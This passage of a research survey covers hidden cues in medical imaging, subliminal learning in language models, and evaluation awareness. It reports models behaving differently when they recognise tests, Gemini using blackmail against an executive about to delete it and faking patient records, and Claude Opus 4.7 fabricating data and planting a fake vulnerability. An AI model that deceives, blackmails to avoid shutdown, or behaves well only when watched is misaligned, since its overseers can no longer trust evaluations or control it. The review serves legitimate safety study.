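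Gichoya and colleagues give weaker evidence about people than Liu and He do. They refer to a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that recognising race from a scan is almost impossible. They did not set radiologists the same task with labelled examples to learn from, so the study does not show that radiologists would still fail after such training.

As with the photograph collections, fairly modest networks seem to have been enough for a task that people apparently could not do. The networks were standard image classifiers, and on one dataset a 34-layer network scored 0.97, while a 121-layer network of a different design scored 0.94.

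### Confounders in heart scans

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, studied how AI predicts demographics from ultrasound videos of the heart, using videos from Stanford and from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. A network trained on Stanford videos predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.93 on new Stanford videos, but race with only 0.71 to 0.74. Networks trained on Cedars-Sinai videos of the same view of the heart scored between 0.54 and 0.60 for race.

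Duffy and colleagues suspected that the networks were recognising confounders, such as age or sex, that differed between racial groups in the data. To test this, they built datasets in which race and sex were correlated to varying degrees. At a bias of 80%, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women.

A network that knew nothing about race could exploit this by recognising sex and answering "White" for men. If it recognises sex correctly with probability s, and the bias is b, its accuracy at predicting race is

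bs + (1 − b)(1 − s)

The first term covers patients who fit the pattern and whose sex the network gets right. The second covers patients who break the pattern and whose sex the network gets wrong, so the two errors cancel out. With s = 0.8, accuracy is 50% when b is 0.5, 68% when b is 0.8, and 80% when b is 1.

The real networks behaved much like this. When Duffy and colleagues varied the bias in age or sex, the AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. At the highest bias, it was close to the networks' AUROC for recognising sex or age directly. Changing the proportion of each race had little effect on how well the networks predicted sex or age.

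This shows that a network can use sex to predict race, but sex explains very little of the prediction in the original data. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men. A network that recognised sex perfectly and used nothing else would distinguish these two groups with an AUROC of only

(0.585 + 0.459) / 2 ≈ 0.52

where 0.459 is the proportion of Black patients who were women. When the researchers balanced the sexes, the AUROC for recognising White patients fell only from 0.59 to 0.57.

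Other confounders probably contributed more. Many illnesses were more common in one group than another, and some of them change how the heart looks. Using only a list of each patient's illnesses, Duffy and colleagues distinguished White patients from others with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as the network did from the videos. Known confounders could therefore account for all of the network's modest ability, although the experiment does not prove that the network used them.

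The same explanation works less well for chest X-rays, where age, sex, disease and build together gave at most 0.65, far below what the networks achieved from the images. Duffy and colleagues do not claim that their result extends to other kinds of scan.

The way hospitals take images could be another source of cues, as it was for photographs. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks still predicted race well when trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital location. Differences between machines are therefore an unlikely explanation, but staff can choose different settings for different patients on the same machine. Duffy and colleagues note as a limitation that the same model of ultrasound machine was the most common at both hospitals in their study. A network that worked at both could still have depended on some characteristic of that machine.

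In both studies, researchers trained networks specifically to predict race. The results show that the images contain information about race, but not whether a network trained to find disease also uses it.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a language model acquires a trait from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, summarise their work and examine it further. The basic experiment has four steps:

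1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune (train further) a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal. It names cats more often than it did before.

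A person reading the numbers would see no mention of cats. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud's team found the effect consistently in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with public weights.

The effect depends on small differences in what the teacher writes. For example, the teacher might continue a sequence with 412 where the same model without the instruction would have written 413. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues called such tokens "divergent tokens" and found that the effect disappeared when the student did not train on them. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reached a similar result using EK-FAC, a method for estimating which tokens most influenced the student. For most animals, the most influential tokens were largely divergent ones, and training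 on the most influential non-divergent tokens did not reproduce the effect. In the OLMo language model, however, divergent tokens were a less reliable guide to which tokens were influential.

Researchers can identify 412 as a cue by running the teacher with and without its instruction, but they have no rule that would let a person infer a love of cats from the number itself.

### Is subliminal learning an artefact?

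Nief and colleagues argue that the effect arises from LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning. Instead of adjusting all of a model's weights, LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is a table of original weights, A and B are two much smaller tables, and α controls the size of the correction. The rank, r, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

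In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. They suggest that at certain ranks, the easiest way for the student to match the teacher's numbers is to adopt the preference that produced them. With more trainable weights, the student can presumably learn the numbers directly.

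The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before a conversation. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one student on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, with a prompt stating that the student was ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with only 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. In other experiments, they switched off the LoRA correction only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt, and most of the effect vanished. The preference therefore depended on text that people could read, even though they could not perceive the cue in the training data.

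Even if the effect is an artefact, it could be harmful. Many developers use LoRA, and a preference that appears in 98% of answers under one prompt is a large change in behaviour. Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation where the original effect was strongest, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A few other preferences did not show the usual relationship with rank. Their evidence is good for the two small open models they mainly studied, but it does not explain the effect in the larger commercial models.

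*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that transfer varied with the model and the trait. Paraphrasing the training data often failed to prevent transfer, so at least some of the signal can survive a change of wording. Liminal training, a modified form of fine-tuning, reduced transfer while preserving much of what the student was supposed to learn. Fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no special preference could also change how often a student named an animal, so some small apparent transfers may be ordinary side effects of fine-tuning.

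These results do not establish that more capable models are more susceptible to subliminal learning. The strongest early results came from OpenAI's models, which were larger and more capable than the open ones, but they may also have been fine-tuned differently. Among the small open models, Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. Subliminal learning is also an unusual kind of cue use, because the numbers change the student's weights during training and are absent when it later answers a question about animals.

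### What it takes to name a hidden cue

In these studies, people usually identified a hidden cue by comparing the material with a record of how it was produced, rather than by looking harder at the material itself. Saleknia and Sabokrou needed the original image sizes, Duffy and colleagues used patients' medical records, and the research on divergent tokens required running the teacher model a second time without its instruction. The cue in chest X-rays has been harder to name partly because the available records explain little of it. More detailed records, such as the settings for each exposure, would let researchers test more explanations.

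People might also learn to recognise some hidden cues with training, as the grandmasters learned new concepts from AlphaZero. But the grandmasters had examples to practise on, and the radiologists had less help.

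## Whether models get better at recognising tests as they grow

A made-up name, a multiple-choice layout or an overly convenient story can reveal that a prompt is a safety test. If larger language models pick up more of these cues, or fainter ones, they should get better at telling tests from real use. Researchers have found evidence for and against this improvement, partly because they measure evaluation awareness in different ways.

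Most later work builds on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, divided evenly into four groups. Two groups were chats, one from tests and one from real use. In the other two, the model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. Nine leading models and two human reviewers judged which transcripts came from tests.

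| | AUROC on chats | AUROC on agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 0.71–0.77 | 0.95 |
| Human reviewers | 0.81 | 0.996 |

The two reviewers did better than every model, though two is a very small sample. The opposite happened with the photograph collections, where even a tiny network beat people. The models' explanations also included cues that people can name, such as formatting and artificial web pages. Some of the strongest models recognised particular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by name.

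### What asking a model can miss

Needham and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by asking. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, refined this method. They followed each of 746 transcripts with several questions, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. A transcript's score is the share of answers that say "test":

P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

where K is the number of questions and each v is 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use". If four answers out of five say "test", the score is 0.8.

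The AUROC of these scores depends only on how they rank the transcripts. This is useful because the models in the 2025 study classified too many transcripts as tests, and asking about tests may itself encourage that. The ranking stays the same if the question raises every score equally, but the AUROC will still be wrong if the question raises the scores of ambiguous transcripts more than others.

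How often a model classifies tasks as tests depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motivation behind some programming and business tasks, it classified at most 5% as tests, compared with more than 89% when they asked where the same tasks came from. They therefore used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best combination of up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20.

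Even with good questions, this method measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. During ordinary work, the model may never consider that it is being tested. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would recognise unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

### What a probe can miss

A linear probe avoids the need to ask. Several studies use a method that Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2025:

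1. Researchers give the model about 200 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with two possible answers.
2. In each layer, they average the model's activity for the answers that indicate a test, and subtract the average for the answers that indicate real use. The difference is a direction in the layer's activity.
3. They run 400 other prompts through the model, half from tests and half from real use, and measure how far the activity points in that direction.
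4. They calculate an AUROC for each layer and usually report the best one.

Using similar probes, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models it examined. But a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies tests, such as their format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined this possibility in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. She trained an ordinary probe to tell benchmark questions from casual requests to a chatbot, then gave it requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. She trained a second probe on tests and real requests in both formats. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

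| Prompt | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0% | 100% |
| Real request, casual format | 0% | 0% |
| Real request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe responded almost entirely to the format of the requests rather than their tone. Rewriting them in formal, academic language without changing their layout had almost no effect.

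The second probe's success suggests that the model also encodes something about a prompt's purpose. But all the real requests came from one collection of conversations, and the tests came from different sources. The probe may have learned to recognise the collection, as Liu and He's networks did with photographs. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from safety tests as tests, so a probe trained on exam-like questions may be useless for safety tests, which matter most here.

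### What written reasoning can leave out

Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions being tested. This measures verbalised awareness and captures suspicions that arise without prompting. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs where it schemed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often.

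But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If r is the share of tests that a model recognises, and m is the share of recognised tests that it mentions, then

verbalised awareness = r × m

A model that recognises 80% of tests and mentions it in half of those will mention it in 40% of all tests, the same share as a model that recognises half and mentions it in 80% of those. Models that answer without writing out their reasoning mention that they may be in a test less than 1% of the time, but this is weak evidence of how much they recognise. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the turns in its behavioural audits, mostly with no mention in the text.

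### A power law that does not hold within families

The strongest claim that evaluation awareness grows with size comes from Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They applied the probe method to 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters and reported a power law, which has the form

D = c × Nᵏ

where D is the distance of the best layer's AUROC from 0.5, N is the number of parameters, and c and k are constants. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in size multiplies D by the same amount. If D were 0.10 for a model with 1 billion parameters and grew by half with each tenfold increase, it would be 0.15 at 10 billion and about 0.23 at 100 billion. It would pass 0.5 at 10,000 billion parameters, which is impossible because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. A power law could therefore describe only part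 of the range.

Using the distance from 0.5 also counts a probe that ranks the prompts backwards as a success. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) later found this in Phi-3 Medium, one of the models in the 2025 study. Its strongest layer by this measure had an AUROC of 0.22, so real requests usually scored as more test-like than tests did. The probe was picking up a difference between the two groups, but probably not the intended one.

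The choice of models is another weakness. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen family, whose results did not rise with size, because earlier research suggested that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks during training. Five of the ten other models named in the paper belong to the Gemma 3 family, and the largest Gemma 3 model did not follow the trend. The result for GPT-OSS-20B also depended on the template used to format its conversations.

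In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same kind of probe on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and also asked each model directly whether the prompts came from tests.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
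| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

Both measures fell as the Gemma 2 models grew, but neither showed a steady trend in Qwen 2.5. With 200 prompts of each kind, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.025. The difference between the two largest Qwen models could therefore be noise, but the fall across Gemma 2 is too large to be explained that way. Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest probe result but did no better than guessing when asked, possibly in part because it gave a usable answer only 60% of the time.

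Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised the prompts. He gave each model the first 60% of a prompt and compared its continuation with the real one. Qwen's continuations were no closer to the real text than those of the other model families. Every model, including Qwen, also predicted these prompts less well than similar ones from the same dataset. These checks can't rule out that the models were trained on text about AI testing in general, but they weaken the reason for excluding Qwen.

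The layer with the strongest signal was near the end of the network in the smaller Gemma 2 models and two of the smaller Qwen models, but among the first few layers in the two largest Qwen models. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the context of a prompt more abstractly. But the first few layers do little to relate the words of a prompt to each other, so a probe that works best there may simply be responding to which words appear.

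### A wider survey of open models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, complicate both sets of results. They used the same kind of probe on prompts from the same dataset and found that its AUROC rose between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, from 0.675 to 0.755 in the base models and from 0.687 to 0.707 in the instruction-tuned versions. Manek had found a drop of almost 0.1 between the same two sizes. Because the same method gave opposite trends, the results are weak evidence for any law relating model size to test recognition.

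Nayan and colleagues also asked 37 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to classify chats from Needham's collection. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance. The AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, below the human reviewers' score.

Even this modest rise may partly reflect better recognition of formats. When the researchers used Devbunova's prompts, which separate format from purpose, scores for the tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and from 0.644 to 0.491, respectively. A Gemma 3 model with only 1 billion parameters had the best score on these prompts, 0.622.

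The measures also barely agreed with each other. Models that classified chats well did not tend to have stronger probe results or do better on the format-controlled prompts. A scaling law for one measure would therefore be of little use for predicting the others.

### Newer commercial models score higher

The evidence for growth is more consistent among commercial models. Li and colleagues tested eight of them, along with four open models:

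| Company | Model | Released | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.76 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 0.76 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 0.87 |

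Each company's newest model scored highest among its own models. But release date is a poor substitute for size, which these companies do not publish. Anthropic's Opus model is newer than its Haiku model, but it is also a more powerful type of model, since Haiku is the company's small, cheap line. Either or both of these differences could explain the higher score. Google's two models are easier to compare because both belong to its Pro line. The newer one scored 0.11 higher, but it could be larger, better trained, or more familiar with published tests.

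These scores don't show that models have overtaken people. Devbunova gives the human score in the 2025 study as about 0.92 across all transcripts, but Li and colleagues used a different set of transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 in the earlier study and 0.76 in the later one, so the choice of transcripts and questions can change a score as much as a new model release does.

### The model that wrote the transcript

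Part of the problem is that a model's judgement of whether a transcript came from a test depends on which model wrote the replies. Li and colleagues measured this using real conversations, mostly about coding, with six different models. Six judge models each scored about 50 conversations from each of these models. None of the conversations came from a test, so a perfect judge would have given them all the same low score.

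The researchers divided the variance in the scores into four parts. The judging model explained 27.08%, the model that wrote the transcript explained 11.25%, and particular pairings of the two explained 3.21%. The remaining 58.47% came from differences between individual conversations and other unexplained variation.

Every judge rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Models gave their own family's transcripts nearly the same average score as those from other families (0.498 against 0.521), so this result was not simply a preference for familiar writing.

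People might bring different tasks to different models, so the researchers reduced each conversation to the user's first message and the model's reply. They then replaced the model's reply with the judge's own and repeated the judgement. The scores below show how test-like the conversations seemed.

| Conversations from | With the original reply | With the judge's own reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
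| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

The requests people sent to Opus looked slightly more like tests than those sent to GPT-5.4, but the style of the replies reversed the order. Having the judge rewrite the last few messages of a full conversation did not solve the problem either. Even after the judge replaced the last nine messages, the original author still explained about 10% of the variance.

This effect can distort comparisons between models. For instance, a Claude model must distinguish tests it has just taken from real conversations that GPT or Gemini models wrote, and the style of those conversations makes them look more like tests. A partial correction for authorship raised the AUROC of the six main commercial models by 0.03 to 0.07. Choosing questions for each model had already raised it by as much as 0.08. OpenAI's score rose by only 0.05 from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, so errors of this size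 could create or hide that rise. The rises for Anthropic and Google are larger and harder to dismiss, although the table gives uncorrected scores.

The authorship effect is also the closest thing in this research to an unnamed cue. Li and colleagues traced it to the style of the replies, but not to particular features of that style. Those features might be ordinary ones that a person could identify by comparing replies, such as length or the use of headings, and nobody has yet shown that people would miss them.

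### From format to context

To find out which cues models use, Singh and Chaudhary asked six models with between about 1 and 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their answers. Half of the prompts came from the dataset used for the probes. The rest were either school mathematics problems from a well-known benchmark or real conversations. A larger model then sorted each explanation by its main reason:

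- **Task formatting:** the prompt has a layout typical of tests, such as a list of options marked A to D.
- **Synthetic input:** the details look invented, such as a traveller arriving in "Exampleville".
- **Memorisation:** the model recognises a known benchmark.
- **Meta-reasoning:** the model works out from the situation that someone is checking its abilities.

| Model | Task formatting | Synthetic input | Memorisation | Meta-reasoning |
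|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.5% | 52.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini (about 4B) | 38.5% | 51.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5% | 58.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.5% | 39.0% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.5% | 32.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium (14B) | 28.0% | 32.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

Singh and Chaudhary group synthetic input and task formatting together as surface cues. These make up 90% to 96% of the reasons in the three models below 5 billion parameters, and 60% to 66% in the two largest. Most of the decline is in synthetic input. Task formatting falls only from an average of 39% in the three smaller models to 31% in the three larger ones, so the larger models still mention format often.

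The researchers also measured which words influenced the answers of the two Phi-3 models. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank input and moves towards the real prompt in 50 steps. At each step, it records how strongly each token pushes the model towards answering "evaluation" instead of "deployment". The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total effect in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium.

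Singh and Chaudhary take this as a sign that the larger model uses the meaning of the whole prompt. That is possible, but a model that added up many faint cues would also spread its attention over more tokens. Researchers could test between the two explanations by rewording the whole prompt while keeping the situation the same. If the model's answer depends on the situation, it should stay the same.

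The evidence about reasons is also limited, because six small models cannot show what the largest ones do, and the explanations may not describe how the models reached their answers. Larger models also write better explanations, so the table may partly reflect how well each model explains itself. For example, a small model might recognise a famous benchmark but mention only its layout. However, the large commercial models in Needham's study also named benchmarks and reasoned about why someone might be asking them a question.

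If the shift towards context is real, it differs from a shift towards cues that people cannot name. Suppose a tester asks a model to sort a company's email, and the inbox contains proof that the manager is committing fraud, along with an easy way to expose him. The model might suspect a test because real inboxes rarely present such a neat dilemma. People can easily name that cue, but it is hard to remove because the dilemma is what the tester wants to study. People may not notice a faint compression trace in a picture, but once they know about it, they can often weaken it without changing what the picture shows.

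### Size and training stage

Models of different sizes usually differ in training too, so following one model through training isolates the effect of training more directly. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that its verbalised awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. The model's size did not change, so size cannot explain the increase.

These figures come from a set of artificial scenarios that Anthropic found to be very similar to ones it had used in training. The model may have learned to recognise that kind of scenario instead of becoming better at spotting tests in general. It could also have become more likely to mention that it recognised a test, without recognising more of them. If it recognised 90% of the scenarios throughout, but went from mentioning this in 22% of those cases to 89%, the result would be the same.

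Apollo Research and OpenAI found a similar pattern in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Both models mentioned tests more often after training meant to stop them from scheming, and also after ordinary reinforcement learning to improve their abilities. The second finding is more surprising because that training was not meant to teach them about safety tests. One possible reason is that a program or another model grades many of the tasks in reinforcement learning, and working out how the grader judges answers can help a model score well.

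Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, seems to matter in open models. Nayan and colleagues found that it raised the AUROC for classifying chats by 0.05 to 0.17. If AUROC rises by 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, that is equivalent to making the model roughly 5 to 270 times larger. Letting Qwen3 models write out their reasoning first made almost no difference.

But a base model may do badly because it has not been tuned to answer questions. The probe results support this explanation, since a probe does not need the model to answer. Nayan and colleagues report probe results for both the base and instruction-tuned versions of 11 Gemma, Llama and Qwen2 models, and the instruction-tuned version had the higher AUROC in only four. Tuning seems to have made the models better at reporting a difference that many of them already encoded.

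To separate the effect of size from that of training, a developer would have to train several sizes of one model in the same way and test each on the same transcripts at the same stages of training. Published comparisons of commercial models use finished products, so they cannot show how much of the improvement between releases is due to size.

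## Whether detecting a cue changes what a model does

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, and a network may encode a patient's race without using it to diagnose disease. The only way to show whether a model relies on a cue is to change the cue and see whether the output changes. Ramos and colleagues did this by rearranging the compression settings of photographs, and the predicted labels changed. This is harder with chest X-rays, because nobody can change a patient's race in an image without changing anything else.

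### Race in disease detectors

Gichoya and colleagues tested whether networks trained to detect disease also encode information about race. They kept a trained network fixed, replaced its final layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The new layer could do so, and they concluded that such networks risk using race in their diagnoses. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues examined whether that conclusion follows. They repeated the test on two public collections of X-rays, and included networks that could not have learned to use race for diagnosis. The table gives the AUROC for recognising each group in one of the collections.

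| What the fixed network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Features from the network trained on photographs, which included no X-rays, were as useful for predicting race as features from the disease detectors.

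A layer can contain information that the model's final answer does not use. Suppose a network computes two independent features, x₁ and x₂, with equal variance. If disease depends on x₁ + x₂ and race on x₁ − x₂, a new final layer can recover race perfectly. But the sum and difference are uncorrelated, so knowing race does not help predict disease.

Glocker and colleagues therefore tried other tests. They trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together, and it detected disease about as well as a network trained on disease alone. This suggests that race adds little to disease detection, although a network that already used race would also gain little from being trained to predict it. They then looked at the main ways the disease detector's features varied between patients. The largest variation separated sick patients from healthy ones, with no visible grouping by race. Statistical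 tests did find some differences between racial groups in the network's outputs.

Error rates also differed. The researchers set the detector so that it wrongly cleared 20% of all patients who had something to find. It wrongly cleared 23% of such Black patients in one collection and 25% in the other. When the researchers resampled the test patients so that the groups matched in age and disease, these figures fell to 20% and 21%, so most of the difference came from who was in the test set. Even after matching, the detector found 72% of cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients in the first collection, compared with 78% in White patients.

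Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the detectors used race, but could not rule out a weak effect. They did not test whether removing the information about race changed the diagnoses. The remaining gap could also come from wrong diagnoses in the training data.

### A signal that models rarely mention

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an August 2026 study by Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, compares what six open models encode about being tested with what they write. The models have 7 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. The probe distinguished tests from real use in all six models.

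They then gave each model 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, collected three answers to each, and had GPT-5.4 rate the answers for signs that the model knew it was being tested, from 0 (no sign) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). The share of answers with any sign ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron, the largest model, to 6.1% for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3, and most of these signs were weak or ambiguous.

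If the internal signal led to the mentions, prompts with a stronger signal should have produced more of them. But the rank correlation between signal strength and mentions stayed below 0.19 in every layer of every model. For four of the six models, the probe did no better than randomly chosen directions. These results are limited evidence that the signal and the mentions are unrelated, because every prompt came from a test and mentions were rare, so even a real relationship would be hard to detect.

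While four of the models were writing, the researchers also pushed the models' internal activity towards the "evaluation" end of the probe's direction. At its strongest, this raised the average score by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and sometimes wrote nothing.

The direction can affect what a model writes, but the experiment does not show that it has much effect at its normal strength, because the researchers added more of it than the prompts produced. Subtracting it would be a better test, but the scores were already so close to zero that they had little room to fall. The experiment also measured only whether models talked about tests, not whether they became more honest or safer.

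Olmo3's developers publish versions from several stages of training, so the researchers could hold size constant. The table shows the share of answers with any sign of test awareness.

| Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

The base models already encoded the difference between tests and real requests. Training on example answers made the probe more accurate and changed its direction, but later training stages barely changed the direction further. In the 32-billion-parameter model, steering had the largest effect on the base version, although the paper's summary describes the effect as growing at every stage.

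### Suppressing the signs of a test

For safety, what matters is whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define this as

ED = P(test) − P(use)

where each P is the rate of some behaviour, such as deception, in that setting. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, but the tests themselves suppress scheming by 20 percentage points. The rate in real use is then 25%, and a developer who promised to keep it below 10% would pass the test and break the promise. Running the same test more often would not reveal this.

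Developers can estimate the difference by making a model less able to recognise a test. Anthropic has done this by suppressing internal representations of being tested and repeating its automated behaviour tests. The results appear in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, a page of commentary on AI safety, collects the rates of misaligned behaviour, here in order of release:

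| Model | Normal | With test representations suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 12% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% |

Misaligned behaviour rose in all four models. This is causal evidence, which probes cannot provide, but its meaning is open to dispute. In the first three models, the increase was mostly in cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's alternative explanation that Opus 4.6 may check whether it is being tested as part of recognising misuse, in real use as well as in tests. Suppressing this check would then remove a protection that real users also have.

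That explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because its largest increase was in deception that nobody asked for. It fabricated data, claimed to be human, and planted a fake vulnerability in code after failing to find a real one. The rate stayed below 2%, but Anthropic called the results "moderately concerning" and suspected that the model had learned honesty in training environments that were obviously artificial.

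The method can underestimate or overestimate the effect of test awareness on behaviour. In one very unrealistic setting, suppression reduced signs of test awareness in Opus 4.6 only from 98% to 62%, so the full effect could be larger than the measured one. Suppression may also change behaviour directly. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied a model trained to act differently in tests, and split the usual steering direction into one part for recognising the situation and another for choosing the action. Suppressing both together could change the action even if recognition had nothing to do with it.

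Researchers have also edited models' written reasoning. In their work on scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that removing reasoning about being tested increased covert behaviour, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that inserting such reasoning reduced covert behaviour. But Jonnalagadda (2026) reports that when Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed similar sentences in open reasoning models, behaviour changed little. A model may still recognise a test after a sentence about it is deleted, so a small effect does not show that recognising a test has little influence on behaviour.

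### When recognising a test makes behaviour worse

In Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examine Gemini in three sets of invented situations. In one, the model must complete a clinic's patient records before an audit and can fake the missing entries. In another, it has to guess a number from unreliable hints but can open the file that contains the answer. In the third, it learns that an executive who is about to delete it is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail him.

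Another model identified runs in which Gemini's reasoning showed clear signs of treating the situation as artificial. Gemini acted unethically in those runs almost as often as it did overall. It did so less often when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more often when its reasoning described a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In one run, it called blackmail the "solution" to a "classic puzzle setup".

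An average effect near zero can therefore result from two strong effects that cancel out. Suppose a model normally misbehaves in 20% of runs. If seeing a trap lowers that rate to 0%, seeing a puzzle raises it to 40%, and the model sees each equally often, the average is still 20%.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar split in Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries.

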